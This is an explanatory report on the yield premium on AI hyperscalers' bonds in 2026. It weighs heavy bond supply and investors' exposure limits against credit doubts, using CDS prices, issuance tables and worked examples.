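Most of the fund managers in the September coverage expected the AI companies to repay their debts but still wanted extra yield to lend to them. These views are consistent because managers care about the size of a possible loss as well as its probability. If a company defaults and bondholders lose 60 cents on the dollar, a fund with 1% of its money in the company's bonds loses 0.6%, while a fund with 3% loses 1.8%. The chance of default is the same, but few managers would triple their holding for the same yield.

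A higher yield on new bonds also lowers the price of old ones. If a company sells new bonds at a spread of 90 bp, investors won't buy its nearly identical old bonds at 70 bp, so the old bonds' price falls until the two spreads roughly match. All the company's bonds then trade about 20 bp wider, even though investors think it is as likely to repay as before.

Most borrowers limit this effect by waiting for a better moment to sell bonds. According to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026), the hyperscalers kept borrowing even after their spreads had widened by about 30 bp, because borrowing at 5.5% to 7% is cheap for companies that have earned almost 18% a year on their investments. Buyers therefore had to make almost all of the adjustment.

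In late September, Goldman Sachs Asset Management was underweight the hyperscalers, meaning it owned less of their debt than the index did. Lindsay Rosner, one of its heads of fixed income, said the main reason was that more bonds were coming, and that the team remained positive about AI, as 金融界's *高盛资产管理低配大型云服务商 预计发债潮将持续* (2026) reports. Other investors already held as much hyperscaler debt as they could and had to sell some before buying new bonds, according to John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson, quoted in 后's *测试市场极限！美国6家超大型AI企业今年狂发2400亿美元债券，为何遇冷* (2026).

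### How much did the AI companies borrow?

The five hyperscalers sold about $35 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Baynes (2026). They sold $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Goldman Sachs expected them to sell $420 billion in 2027, according to the KSL story. That is about as much as the total debt on the five companies' balance sheets in May 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

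Published totals for 2026 vary a lot, mostly because they cover different companies and currencies. The data firm Dealogic counted six companies worldwide. The largest total in the table comes from Goldman's Amanda Lynam, quoted in Pound Sterling Live (2026), and covers AI-related borrowers of every kind.

| Source | Borrowers | Currencies | Counted up to | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baynes | Five hyperscalers | Dollars | 31 July | $132 billion |
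| TwentyFour Asset Management | Five hyperscalers and SpaceX | Dollars | September | Over $180 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | Five hyperscalers | All | 3 August | $194 billion |
| Dealogic, in 后 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX | All | Mid-July | $244 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, in Pound Sterling Live | All AI-related borrowers | All | August | $489 billion |

The first four totals match almost exactly after adjusting for which bond sales they count. Up to July, Oracle had sold $25 billion of dollar bonds, Alphabet $20 billion, Meta $25 billion, and Amazon $37 billion and then another $25 billion, for a total of $132 billion. Adding SpaceX's bonds and Alphabet's August sale, at $25 billion each, gives $182 billion, in line with TwentyFour's figure.

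Goldman's $194 billion also includes $62 billion in other currencies, such as Alphabet's bonds in sterling, yen and Swiss francs. Nvidia and SpaceX each borrowed $25 billion, and adding those two sales gives Dealogic's $244 billion.

Estimates for the whole AI sector are much less precise. Baynes estimates $300 billion to $570 billion for 2026, and the top of that range matches a Morgan Stanley forecast that Quartz (2026) reported in June. By Goldman's count, borrowing had passed $300 billion before Baynes published the estimate.

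All these totals are gross, meaning they count every new bond. Net issuance subtracts the old bonds that companies repay, and it measures strain better because investors can put the repaid money into new bonds. For the whole US investment-grade market, Goldman expects $2.4 trillion of gross issuance in 2027 but only $1.15 trillion net, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026), so more than half of the new bonds would replace old ones.

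The AI companies have few bonds to repay soon. Jeffrey Papai, the Goldman credit trader, calculated that only about $45 billion of bonds from hyperscalers and chip makers would mature in 2027 and 2028 together, Wallstreetcn reported. Papai also roughly forecast that these companies would sell about $340 billion of bonds in 2027. This figure is lower than Goldman's $420 billion even though it includes chip makers, probably because it leaves out bonds in other currencies.

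If half of the $45 billion matures in 2027, net borrowing by the AI companies is:

$340 billion − $22 billion = $318 billion

They would then account for 14% of the market's gross issuance but 28% of its net issuance. Eufinger and Sakasai similarly put AI-related debt's recent share of net supply at roughly 30%. The hyperscalers' 11% share of gross sales in 2026 therefore understates their demands on investors.

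### Did spreads follow supply?

The timing is consistent with heavy borrowing pushing spreads up. Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon sold $75 billion of bonds in just over three weeks in June and July. Soon afterwards, Bank of America's analysts estimated that the hyperscalers' bonds yielded about 60 bp more than others of similar rating and maturity, the largest premium of any investment-grade sector. The September averages imply a premium of about 38 bp on a similar basis, although the two estimates cover different companies and come from different banks.

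Janus Henderson's managers compared technology and industrial bonds with the same rating, in a comparison republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). In November 2025, BBB bonds in both sectors had spreads of about 100 bp. By the end of June 2026, technology spreads had widened by 10 bp and industrial spreads had narrowed by about the same amount. Heavy technology borrowing would explain this gap, but so would growing doubts about Oracle, one of the largest BBB technology borrowers.

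In giving trading advice, Papai also assumed that bond supply affected spreads. In September Papai expected AI spreads to narrow for a month or two because few bond sales were due in the fourth quarter. A pause of a few months does not make a company much safer, so any narrowing would come mainly from the lack of new bonds. Papai still advised clients to sell into the rally because another wave of borrowing was due in 2027.

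### How does an exposure limit raise the spread?

A hypothetical fund with $10 billion of assets and a 2% per-company limit can hold up to $200 million of any one company's debt. If it already owns $150 million of bonds from Calder Cloud, a hypothetical AA-rated data-centre operator, it can buy another $50 million.

The fund also owns $40 million of bonds from a separate company that built one data centre and rents it to Calder. The rent is that company's only income, so if Calder stops paying, its bonds and Calder's both lose value. The fund's risk managers therefore count the company's debt as Calder's.

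| | Counted separately | Counted together |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for Calder | $200 million | $200 million |
| Calder's own bonds | $150 million | $150 million |
| Data-centre company's bonds | – | $40 million |
| Room left for Calder | $50 million | $10 million |

The fund has not bought or sold anything, yet it can now buy only a fifth as much of Calder's next bond sale.

Suppose that Calder wants to borrow $10 billion, and that 300 funds are in the same position. All of them are willing to lend at a spread of 70 bp. They could order $15 billion of bonds if they counted the two companies separately, but because they count them together, they can order only $3 billion.

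Calder has to find the other $7 billion from investors who don't think 70 bp is enough. At 80 bp these investors would buy $3 billion, and at 90 bp they would buy $7 billion. The banks therefore set the spread at 90 bp, and every buyer gets it, including the 300 funds that would have accepted 70 bp. The extra cost to Calder is:

$10 billion × 0.20% = $20 million a year

A fund can exceed its limit without buying anything. If clients withdraw $1 billion from the invented fund, its limit falls to $180 million. Its $190 million of Calder debt is then over the limit, and the fund may have to sell some.

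Loren Moran of Wellington Management said in the KSL story that some institutions were close to their limits once they added the debt of data-centre vehicles to that of the technology companies behind them. Moran did not say how many institutions, and limits vary from fund to fund, so nobody can calculate from this how many basis points the limits added to AI spreads.

The vehicles' debt is large, though. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan estimated that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt by September, including debt from data-centre vehicles, according to Wallstreetcn. The six companies sold about $244 billion of that directly as bonds, based on Goldman's figure of $194 billion plus $25 billion from Nvidia and $25 billion from Alphabet's August sale. The remaining $76 billion or so is probably mostly vehicle debt, such as the $12.5 billion of bonds for Meta's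 Texas data centre.

In August, Lynam expected $300 billion of project and data-centre deals in 2027, on top of the hyperscalers' own bonds. If investors count most of that debt as exposure to the parent companies, they will reach their limits much sooner than they would from the hyperscalers' own bonds alone.

Funds can't always easily tell what counts towards an exposure limit, because a technology company may help to finance a data centre, rent it and supply its equipment. The Bank of England warned in November that such arrangements could hide who would finally bear the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Two funds with the same bonds and the same 2% limit could therefore disagree about how much room they have left.

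Some investors also consider the shares they own. Lynam found that large institutions often had more money in technology shares than in bank shares, and that this made them less willing to buy technology debt. A pension fund might be well under its bond limit for Alphabet and still decide that it has enough money in AI.

Demand for the longest bonds shrank fastest. Zach Ablon said that in early 2026, about 15 of Goldman's insurance clients would each order at least $50 million of 30-year bonds in a large AI deal. By the end of June, that number had halved. Ablon mentioned concentration limits and the bonds' poor performance as possible reasons, so limits may explain only part of the drop.

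### Could the market absorb more?

Goldman's analysts made two estimates of how much more the hyperscalers could borrow. Based on their finances alone, the companies could add around $2 trillion of debt and still have a reasonable amount for an investment-grade borrower. But they could add only $510 billion if none of them grew beyond the size of the largest US banks in the Bloomberg bond index. The gap illustrates the supply argument, because buyers would reach their exposure limits long before the companies' ratings were in danger.

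The banks' debt is only a benchmark, and no bank accounts for more than 2.3% of the index. A hyperscaler could exceed that share because investment-grade indices don't cap their members (some high-yield indices do, at 2% or 3%). Lynam also acknowledged that some clients found the $510 billion too generous. The hyperscalers sell far more long bonds than banks do, and investors treat long bonds as a bigger commitment. At the $420 billion a year that Goldman forecast for 2027, the hyperscalers would use up the $510 billion in about 15 months, or somewhat longer if they sold many of their bonds in other currencies.

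### How much of the bond index is technology?

Technology bonds were worth $805 billion in August, or 10.7% of the $7.5 trillion Bloomberg US corporate index, according to Chief Investment Officer's October article. Amazon made up 1.4% of the index and Oracle 1.3%, making them the fifth- and eighth-largest issuers.

The same article also gives technology a market value of $1.65 trillion, but this seems to be the figure for banking. The article describes technology as about half the size of banking, and $805 billion is 49% of $1.65 trillion. Janus Henderson's figures for the end of June are similar, with technology at about $767 billion and banking at about $1.67 trillion (about 22% of a $7.6 trillion index).

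Technology's share of the index has grown fairly slowly. The market value of its bonds rose by 27.8% between the end of 2024 and August 2026, while that of the whole index rose by 10.3%. Technology's starting share works out to about 9.3%, and it gained less than 1.5 percentage points in 20 months, although the sector accounted for about a quarter of the index's growth.

Index providers were not very concerned. Preston Peacock, head of ICE Data Indices, told *Chief Investment Officer* that technology's weight was "far from levels" that would make investors rethink the market. He put it at about 4.5%, which looks smaller partly because it is a share of a much bigger global index that includes high-yield bonds. Nick Gendron of Bloomberg said that AI borrowing had barely changed the US index's duration, maturity or yield.

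The data support Gendron's claim about duration. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* puts the five hyperscalers at 4.85% of the Bloomberg index in November, with an average duration of 8.4 years against 6.4 for the whole index. Without them, the index's duration would be about 6.3 years. These durations also support Papai's estimate that AI bonds have about 1.3 times the market's duration, rather than Parametric's much higher figure.

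But even a small share of the index can mean a big change for some investors. MetLife Investment Management estimates that AI-linked issuers made up 34.6% of Bloomberg's AA corporate bond index, up from 0.6% in 2020, according to Hedgeweek. For an insurer that wants AA bonds, about a third of the market now depends on the same industry.

The index also measures all the bonds investors already own, while spreads depend on what they will pay for new ones. A fund with a 2% limit that holds Amazon at its index weight of 1.4% can add another 0.6 percentage points. Two more sales the size of July's would be enough to raise Amazon's bonds in the index from about $105 billion to about $150 billion, or 2% of the index.

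An index fund would buy its share of those sales regardless of the price, but managers who choose their own bonds can refuse, and they need a higher yield to buy.

### Why would a buyer wait?

Even investors with plenty of room had a reason to hold off. Take a 30-year bond sold at face value with a 6.375% coupon, the rate Alphabet paid in August. Its duration is about 13. If the bond pays an AI premium of 37 bp, then the buyer earns an extra 0.37% in the first year. The spread only has to widen by a little for the fall in price to cancel that out:

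0.37% / 13.3 ≈ 0.028%, or 2.8 bp

If the spread widens by 50 bp instead, the bond loses about 6.3% of its price. On a $10 million holding, the buyer would lose about $630,000, which is 17 years' worth of the $37,000 annual premium.

Shorter bonds are less sensitive. The table applies the same 37 bp premium to bonds whose coupons match those of Alphabet's five-year, ten-year and 30-year tranches.

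| Bond | Duration | Widening that cancels one year's premium | Price fall if the spread widens by 50 bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year, 4.875% coupon | 4.4 | 8.4 bp | 2.2% |
| 10-year, 5.450% coupon | 7.6 | 4.8 bp | 3.7% |
| 30-year, 6.375% coupon | 13.3 | 2.8 bp | 6.3% |

This helps to explain why the premium was largest on long bonds. Orders for the five-year bonds in Amazon's July sale were reportedly about 20% higher than for the 30-year bonds. Hyperscalers nonetheless borrowed heavily at long maturities, where demand was weaker. TwentyFour calculates that 41% of their 2025 and 2026 borrowing had a maturity beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for the US corporate index.

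Early buyers of one of SpaceX's 30-year bonds saw its yield rise from 6.7% to 7.3% in little more than two weeks, according to 后. A rise that big lowers the bond's price by about 7%, which is more than a year's interest. Higher Treasury yields may have caused some of that loss, rather than a wider spread.

Investors who wait risk missing a gain. If the spread narrows by 10 bp, the price of the 30-year bond rises by 1.3%. An insurer that plans to hold the bond for 30 years can ignore most price changes and collect the premium every year, though it would still do better to buy later if the spread widens.

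A more serious objection to waiting is that Goldman's forecast of $420 billion was public, so investors should already have allowed for it in September's prices. If they had all expected spreads to widen, they would have sold immediately, and spreads would have widened then. On this view, only borrowing that investors did not expect should widen spreads further.

Exposure limits weaken this objection somewhat, because investors who think the bonds have become cheap may not be allowed to buy more. But surprises do matter most, and there were many in 2026.

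### The cost of surprise sales

In May, Barclays expected the five hyperscalers to sell about $240 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026, and in August Goldman forecast about $250 billion. Some investors distrusted the forecasts and held back cash in case supply was higher. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported that by 8 November the companies had sold $296 billion, including $67 billion in a single week, and had passed the top of Goldman's range for the full year.

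Nick Elfner of Breckinridge told Reuters, in the KSL story, that investors could plan for heavy borrowing when a company's managers gave clear guidance. A surprise bond sale a few months after the last one, often at a wider spread, could damage confidence and raise the yield buyers demanded next time. The earlier buyers have lost money on their bonds and know the company may surprise them again.

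That suspicion can be expensive. Hyperscaler spreads widened by 6 to 15 bp on the day of Amazon's July sale. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that the borrower will come back within a year and widen the spread by 10 bp. On a 30-year bond, the expected loss is:

0.5 × 0.10% × 13.3 ≈ 0.67%

This is almost twice what a 37 bp premium earns in a year. A company that convincingly rules out another sale removes this risk without paying anything.

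Amazon's July sale fits Elfner's description. It came less than four months after the company's record March deal, and TwentyFour reports that it surprised the market. Orders for the 30-year bonds were 2.5 times the amount on offer, below the 2026 average of just under 3 times for all investment-grade sales. A month later, orders for Alphabet's 30-year bonds were 4.6 times the amount on offer. Alphabet said that the sale would be its last in the US market that year, Wallstreetcn reported. Both companies had initially offered a concession of up to about 40 bp. Alphabet also has a higher rating, so its promise may not fully explain the large difference in orders.

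The banks may have made the surprises worse. Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg, reported in August that underwriters had begun omitting very large technology deals from their weekly forecasts of new bonds. Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at DoubleLine, said a bank preparing a $20 billion sale would not want to reveal it, because investors might sell the company's bonds in advance. Secrecy helps the borrower on the day of the sale, but if investors know that the forecasts leave out the biggest deals, they have to hold back some cash every week in case one arrives.

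By October, credit strategists were complaining that AI borrowing was "poorly telegraphed", according to *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026). Lynam had suggested in August that a company could address this by selling bonds in one quarter and committing to sell none for the next few. Lynam thought investors could manage even very heavy borrowing if they knew how much was coming and when it would end.

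## Did the premium also reflect doubts about the borrowers' credit?

Fund managers told Reuters in September that default was not what worried them about AI debt. That month, Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, argued that the market was repricing "hyperscaler credit fundamentals", according to *Chief Investment Officer*.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because credit worries can lower a bond's value even if its issuer never defaults. On the long-bond benchmarks above, a fall from AA to BBB adds 53 bp to a 30-year spread and lowers the bond's price by about 7%.

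The managers were almost certainly right that expected defaults alone can't explain the premium. AI issuers paid about 38 bp more than other borrowers with similar ratings and maturities. If bondholders lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, the extra annual chance of default that would justify this is:

0.38% / 0.6 ≈ 0.63%

That is more than four times the average one-year default rate for BBB companies since 1981, and most of the large AI issuers are rated higher, at A or AA. One-year rates understate the risk of long bonds, but not by enough to explain such a large gap for companies this strong.

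Investors may also want to be paid for the risk that several AI borrowers get into trouble together. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* points out that these companies depend on each other. Alphabet has a partnership with Oracle, and Amazon planned to buy a million chips from Nvidia. Five loans to them are riskier as a group than five loans to unrelated companies with the same ratings. This is a concern about credit, but it grows with the amount of AI debt an investor owns, so it overlaps with the supply explanation.

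### Slok's argument from CDS prices

The buyer of a credit default swap (CDS) pays an annual fee, quoted in basis points (bp) of the insured amount. At 100 bp, insuring $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year. In October 2025, insuring hyperscaler debt cost about the same as insuring bank debt. By mid-September 2026 it cost about 60 bp more, according to 鲍's *Apollo警告：云计算巨头信用风险悄然攀升，与银行的CDS利差从零走阔至60基点*, a Wallstreetcn article on Slok's analysis. Bank CDS had barely moved from about 40 bp, so the hyperscaler average must have been near 100 bp.

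Slok's Apollo post, *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story*, rejects another explanation for the rise. Banks that underwrite AI debt may buy CDS to protect themselves while they hold debt they have not yet sold, which pushes up the price even if nobody has become more worried about default. Slok reasoned that such hedging should have raised the price of bank CDS too, because banks are the largest single source of investment-grade bonds. Bank CDS prices had not risen, so he concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers themselves.

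This is good evidence against a general loss of appetite for corporate credit, but weaker evidence against hedging as the cause. Underwriters usually sell a bank's new bonds within a day and have little left to insure. But Matt McQueen of Bank of America told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Treasury & Risk (2026), that selling on data-centre loans could take nine to 12 months instead of the expected three. A bank stuck with such a loan has a reason to buy CDS on the technology company behind the project, but not on another bank. Bank CDS could therefore have stayed flat even if underwriters' hedging caused much of the rise.

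BNY's data support Slok better, at least for bonds. Heavy issuance would normally leave dealers with a stock of bonds, but they were net short of corporate bonds, meaning they had sold more than they owned. They therefore can't have had a large pile of unsold bonds overall. BNY cautions that the figures combine all issuers. The figures also don't cover loans.

Oracle also raises the hyperscaler average considerably. MUFG (2026) put Oracle's CDS at 189 bp on 17 July and the other four companies' at 48 to 76 bp. A simple average of all five is 85 bp, or 45 bp above the banks. Without Oracle the average is 60 bp, less than half as far above the banks. Slok may have averaged the prices differently, but any average that includes Oracle makes the typical hyperscaler look riskier than it was.

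In a note of 15 July, Slok attributed falling demand for hyperscaler bonds to supply and suggested that investors might need wider spreads to absorb more of them (Apollo, 2026). The September argument has a different emphasis, but both could be true.

### Why would anyone insure debt they expect to be repaid?

Suppose a bank will lend at most $3 billion to projects that depend on Calder Cloud, the AA-rated data-centre operator from the earlier example, and has already lent the full amount. If it buys $1 billion of CDS on Calder at 75 bp, it pays $7.5 million a year and can lend another $1 billion. A data-centre loan of that size with a spread of 200 bp would bring in $20 million a year, so the insurance is worth buying.

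At the historical default rate for AA companies, the expected loss on that $1 billion is about $120,000 a year. The bank's opinion of Calder hasn't changed, but it pays over 60 times that amount because it wants room to lend.

In the spring, banks were buying CDS "to open up their credit lines" and do more business with hyperscalers, Bank of America's Matt Mandell said in The Star's *Hyperscaler debt flood fuels derivatives bonanza* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story. According to the copy on Spill, much of the demand came from credit valuation adjustment desks, which manage a bank's losses if a customer fails while it owes money on a derivative. A hyperscaler that borrows in euros and swaps the money into dollars creates this kind of exposure.

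Gavan Nolan of S&P Global told IFR that many banks were hedging credit they had extended to technology companies. Hedgeweek reported that asset managers, including at least one private credit fund, also bought protection.

The price of Meta's credit default swaps is hard to explain without this demand. According to the newsletter Briefs, insuring $10 million of Meta's debt in May cost $73,000 a year, compared with $52,000 for an index of investment-grade companies whose average rating was four notches lower. Based on ratings alone, Meta's insurance would have been cheaper.

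Some hedge funds sold insurance on Meta, expecting to profit. Andrew Weinberg of Saba Capital called it "the best opportunity in AA credit default swaps in a very long time". His firm was selling the insurance, so this was partly a sales pitch. Enough sellers should have brought the price down, but by mid-July the gap between Meta and the index had grown slightly, from 21 bp to about 25 bp. Either there were too few sellers to meet demand, or they had begun to see more risk themselves.

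Oracle's CDS also attract investors who fear an AI slump but have no view on Oracle, since the contracts are, according to MUFG, a liquid proxy for AI debt in general. Part of the CDS price therefore reflects risks at other companies.

Each new data-centre loan can create another buyer of default insurance, so heavy borrowing can raise CDS prices as well as bond spreads. CDS prices are therefore a less independent check on the supply explanation than they first appear.

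### How strong were the borrowers?

The table gives each hyperscaler's rating, the cost of insuring its debt on 17 July and two forecasts of its finances. Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its business minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or use savings.

| Company | S&P rating | Five-year CDS | Five-year default probability implied by CDS | Forecast free cash flow | Forecast debt as a share of equity |
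|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 48 bp | 4% | $33.4 billion | 7% |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 57 bp | 5% | −$25.7 billion (doubtful) | 13% |
| Amazon | AA | 57 bp | 5% | −$30.0 billion | 23% |
| Meta | AA- | 76 bp | 6% | −$25.7 billion (doubtful) | 34% |
| Oracle | BBB- | 189 bp | 15% | missing | missing |

MUFG labels the four stronger companies by rating, so matching the prices to names is an inference. The forecasts come from the data firm FactSet, as 鲍 reported. They show identical cash-flow figures for Alphabet and Meta, and at least one is probably a mistake. The default probabilities assume a 60% loss on default and are much higher than investors actually expect, because CDS prices also reflect hedging demand and compensation for bearing risk.

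Even so, the companies with more debt relative to equity cost at least as much to insure as those with less, from Microsoft at the low end to Meta at the high end. Investors evidently distinguished stronger borrowers from weaker ones, which they would have had little reason to do if only the supply of bonds mattered.

Alphabet's credit stayed strong even as its cash flow worsened. In July it reported its first negative free cash flow since it listed in 2004, but The Next Web put Alphabet's cash at about $49 billion more than its debt. The debt was about 0.6 times annual operating profit, or about seven months of profit before tax and new investment.

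Aon paid almost the same 30-year spread as Alphabet, even though Fitch expected Aon's debt to be about four times a measure of its earnings. The earnings measures for the two companies differ, but their current finances don't justify such similar pricing. Either Alphabet's lenders were charging for the volume of its bonds, or they were weighing risks well beyond those shown in its current accounts.

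Oracle was in a much weaker position. According to MUFG, S&P unexpectedly cut the company's rating on 9 July to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Some funds can't hold speculative-grade bonds, so another cut could force them to sell. Oracle had nearly $100 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg index in August, or 1.3% of the index. Another cut by S&P alone would not remove them from the index, because Bloomberg uses the middle of the three main agencies' ratings, but it would leave less room for a cut by another agency.

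Most of the rise in Oracle's CDS came before the downgrade. The hedge fund Altana Wealth bought protection for about 50 bp in 2025, and by mid-February the price was around 160 bp, Treasury & Risk reported. It rose only another 29 bp by 17 July, even though Oracle was downgraded by S&P and the summer brought heavy borrowing. Oracle's bond sale in February drew more than $115 billion of orders, which shows that investors could doubt a company's credit and still want its bonds at the right price.

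According to a summary in Chief Investment Officer, Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank argued in a research note that fears of declining credit quality may be overblown, because many of the borrowers have investment-grade ratings, modest debts and growing profits. Advisorpedia's *Why Hyperscalers Are Issuing Record Debt* makes a similar case, using J.P. Morgan data on the companies' debt relative to their total value.

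This describes Alphabet and Microsoft well in 2026 but fits Oracle badly. It is also less reassuring about the 2030s, when the companies will owe much more and their 30-year bonds will still be decades from maturity.

### Would the data centres earn enough?

Ordinary debt ratios leave out some of what the companies have already promised to pay. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the five hyperscalers had $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, more than one and a half times the roughly $420 billion of debt on their balance sheets in May. A lease commits the tenant to pay rent for years, whether or not it still needs the building, so for a lender it is a lot like debt.

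Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) cites a higher estimate from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which found that the major hyperscalers might have $1.65 trillion of "hidden debts". The estimates vary widely depending on which promises are counted.

To meet these commitments, the companies need their income to grow very quickly. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* identifies the assumption as operating cash flow rising from $600 billion to $2 trillion. Forecasts put the five companies' capital spending above $1 trillion in 2027. Cash flow would have to rise by two-thirds from $600 billion just to cover that year's spending, leaving nothing to repay debt.

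Slok warned in a July note for Apollo that more efficient models, cheaper competitors or slow adoption by businesses could cause demand for computing to level off. S&P Global found that investors were still positive about the sector but were paying more attention to whether the spending was sustainable and when it would produce returns.

A shortfall would hurt some borrowers far more than others. Alphabet could still use its advertising income to pay the rent on the leases it had signed, but a company that only rents out computing capacity would have no other income. John Queen of Capital Group told *Chief Investment Officer* that this is why he avoids companies with a single source of revenue.

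CoreWeave, which rents out data-centre capacity, is the clearest example of a borrower whose credit investors doubted. The yield on one of its five-year bonds rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, and its CDS implied a chance of default above 60% within five years, according to a press report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). The same rough method puts Alphabet's chance of default at about 5% in July. CoreWeave's bonds are not investment grade, so they were not part of September's 115 bp average, but the company is in the same business as some of the hyperscalers' weaker suppliers and tenants.

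### Did the weaker borrowers' spreads widen most?

If doubts about credit caused the premium, weaker companies should have paid most of it, whereas a premium caused by the supply of bonds should have depended more on how much a company borrowed than on its credit strength.

The gap was larger among weaker borrowers. On 17 July, MUFG put investment-grade technology spreads at 83 bp, against 76 bp for the whole investment-grade market. In high yield, technology spreads were 340 bp, against a market average of 267 bp. Technology spreads were therefore 9% wider than the market's in investment grade and 27% wider in high yield. Some of the high-yield gap, though, reflected investors' fear that AI would take business away from traditional software companies.

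The evidence on the hyperscalers conflicts. Advisor Perspectives called the fear about credit "an Oracle story", because the other four companies' bond spreads had been fairly flat since the start of 2025. July charts from Apollo (2026) also exclude Oracle, but they show hyperscaler spreads widening steadily on bonds with seven to 11 years left to maturity. Alphabet paid wider spreads on the bonds it sold in August than on those it sold in February, which supports Apollo's account.

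Alphabet's rise is easier to explain by the amount of debt it had sold than by doubts about its credit. It had sold $114 billion since the start of 2025, the most of any AI-related borrower, but still owed little.

Microsoft had positive free cash flow and seems to have sold no bonds, so neither its finances nor its borrowing should have made its debt expensive to insure. Yet its CDS cost 48 bp, almost as much as the 51 bp for the index, which has an average rating seven notches lower. The most likely reasons are that banks were hedging and that investors applied a general fear about AI to every company in the sector.

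### Comparing CDS with bonds and shares

A glut of bonds should raise bond spreads more than CDS prices. Growing doubts about the borrowers' credit should raise both by about the same amount at the same maturity, while hedging should raise CDS prices more than bond spreads.

SpaceX allows a fairly clean comparison because it has both CDS and bonds with a five-year maturity. MUFG's figures run from the bond sale on 23 June to 17 July:

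| SpaceX | At the sale | 17 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year CDS | 110 bp | 158 bp | +48 bp |
| 5-year bond | 110 bp | 142 bp | +32 bp |
| 7-year bond | 130 bp | 170 bp | +40 bp |
| 10-year bond | 140 bp | 192 bp | +52 bp |
| 20-year bond | 165 bp | 234 bp | +69 bp |
| 30-year bond | 175 bp | 238 bp | +63 bp |

The CDS spread widened by 16 bp more than the five-year bond's, so a glut of SpaceX's bonds can't have been the whole cause. Investors had become more worried about the company or were paying more to hedge, and probably both. SpaceX's share price had also fallen sharply, which is consistent with worry about the business. Spreads on the long bonds widened about twice as much as the five-year bond's, which could be because long bonds are hard to sell or because SpaceX's finances in 2056 are hard to predict.

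Share prices are another possible check, since a surplus of bonds alone shouldn't make a company's shares fall. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* found that the correlation between share prices and credit spreads rose sharply after 21 July, although spreads moved only modestly. That suggests investors in both markets were reacting to the same news about AI.

Slok's data point the other way, showing that the hyperscalers' shares had done better since late June than the rising price of their CDS would imply. The two findings may cover different companies and periods. A rising share price also doesn't prove that the debt is safe, because borrowing heavily for a risky project can make a company's shares more valuable and its bonds riskier. Shareholders get the profit if the project succeeds, while lenders get only their interest and share the loss if it fails.

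### The same companies' bonds in dollars and euros

Alphabet's dollar and euro bonds have practically the same default risk because the same company owes both. *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (Karoui, 2026) reports that by early August, the hyperscalers had added about $120 billion of net new debt to the dollar index in 2026 and €22 billion to the euro index. Karoui, who writes for the fund manager PIMCO, used this difference to test whether supply explained the premium.

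Karoui built two portfolios of Amazon and Alphabet bonds with the same durations, one in dollars and one in euros. Spreads on both widened in the spring and later recovered, but the euro bonds generally did better between March and August. The gap was still close to its widest in months when the Advisor Perspectives version of Karoui's analysis came out. Karoui concluded that company-specific risks alone could hardly explain the gap and that dollar investors were growing tired of the bonds.

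In July, MUFG found a similar pattern in the wider technology sector. Technology spreads had moved broadly in line with the overall market in euros and sterling, but had become noticeably wider than the overall market's in dollars.

This is the strongest evidence that supply affected spreads, but it probably overstates the effect. Karoui's article also shows that the euro index did modestly better over the year than the dollar index, even with the hyperscalers removed. Some of the gap between the Amazon and Alphabet portfolios may therefore have come from a stronger euro market. A fairer test would first subtract each market's overall change in spreads.

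The difference in supply is also smaller than the dollar and euro totals suggest, because the euro market is smaller. Between 2021 and August 2026, the hyperscalers' share rose by 1.9 percentage points in the dollar index, from 2.9% to 4.8%, and by 1.1 points in the euro index, from 0.1% to 1.2%. Euro supply was also catching up. Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout* counted $48 billion of hyperscaler bonds in European currencies in 2026, more than triple the total for all of 2025.

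Comparing currencies can't rule out doubts about credit, because any effect shared by both sets of bonds cancels out. If investors everywhere had demanded another 20 bp because they distrusted Amazon's spending plans, spreads in both portfolios would have widened by 20 bp and the gap between them would have stayed the same. Such doubts could explain part of the spring widening in both currencies. Amazon and Alphabet are also among the strongest AI borrowers, so the result may not apply to Oracle, whose debt cost more than three times as much to insure.

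## How did the AI companies respond to costlier borrowing?

The largest AI companies responded to costlier debt by raising money in more places, and they kept investing. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all increased their 2026 spending plans between July and October, while the premium on their bonds was attracting attention.

John Queen suggested in Chief Investment Officer that a company expecting returns of 30% to 50% on AI may not care about another 50 or 100 basis points on its spread.

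### A $10 billion data centre at different returns

Suppose a company borrows the full $10 billion cost of a data centre at 6%. The return in this table is the yearly profit as a share of that cost, after deducting equipment wear and tear but before interest and tax.

| Return | Profit before interest | Left after interest at 6% | At 6.5% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million | −$100 million | −$150 million | −$200 million |
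| 6.5% | $650 million | $50 million | 0 | −$50 million |
| 8% | $800 million | $200 million | $150 million | $100 million |
| 17.75% | $1,775 million | $1,175 million | $1,125 million | $1,075 million |
| 30% | $3,000 million | $2,400 million | $2,350 million | $2,300 million |
| 50% | $5,000 million | $4,400 million | $4,350 million | $4,300 million |

Queen is right about the bottom two rows. At a 30% return, an extra 100 bp of interest takes about 4% of the profit left after interest. At 8% it takes half, and at 6.5% it turns a small profit into a small loss.

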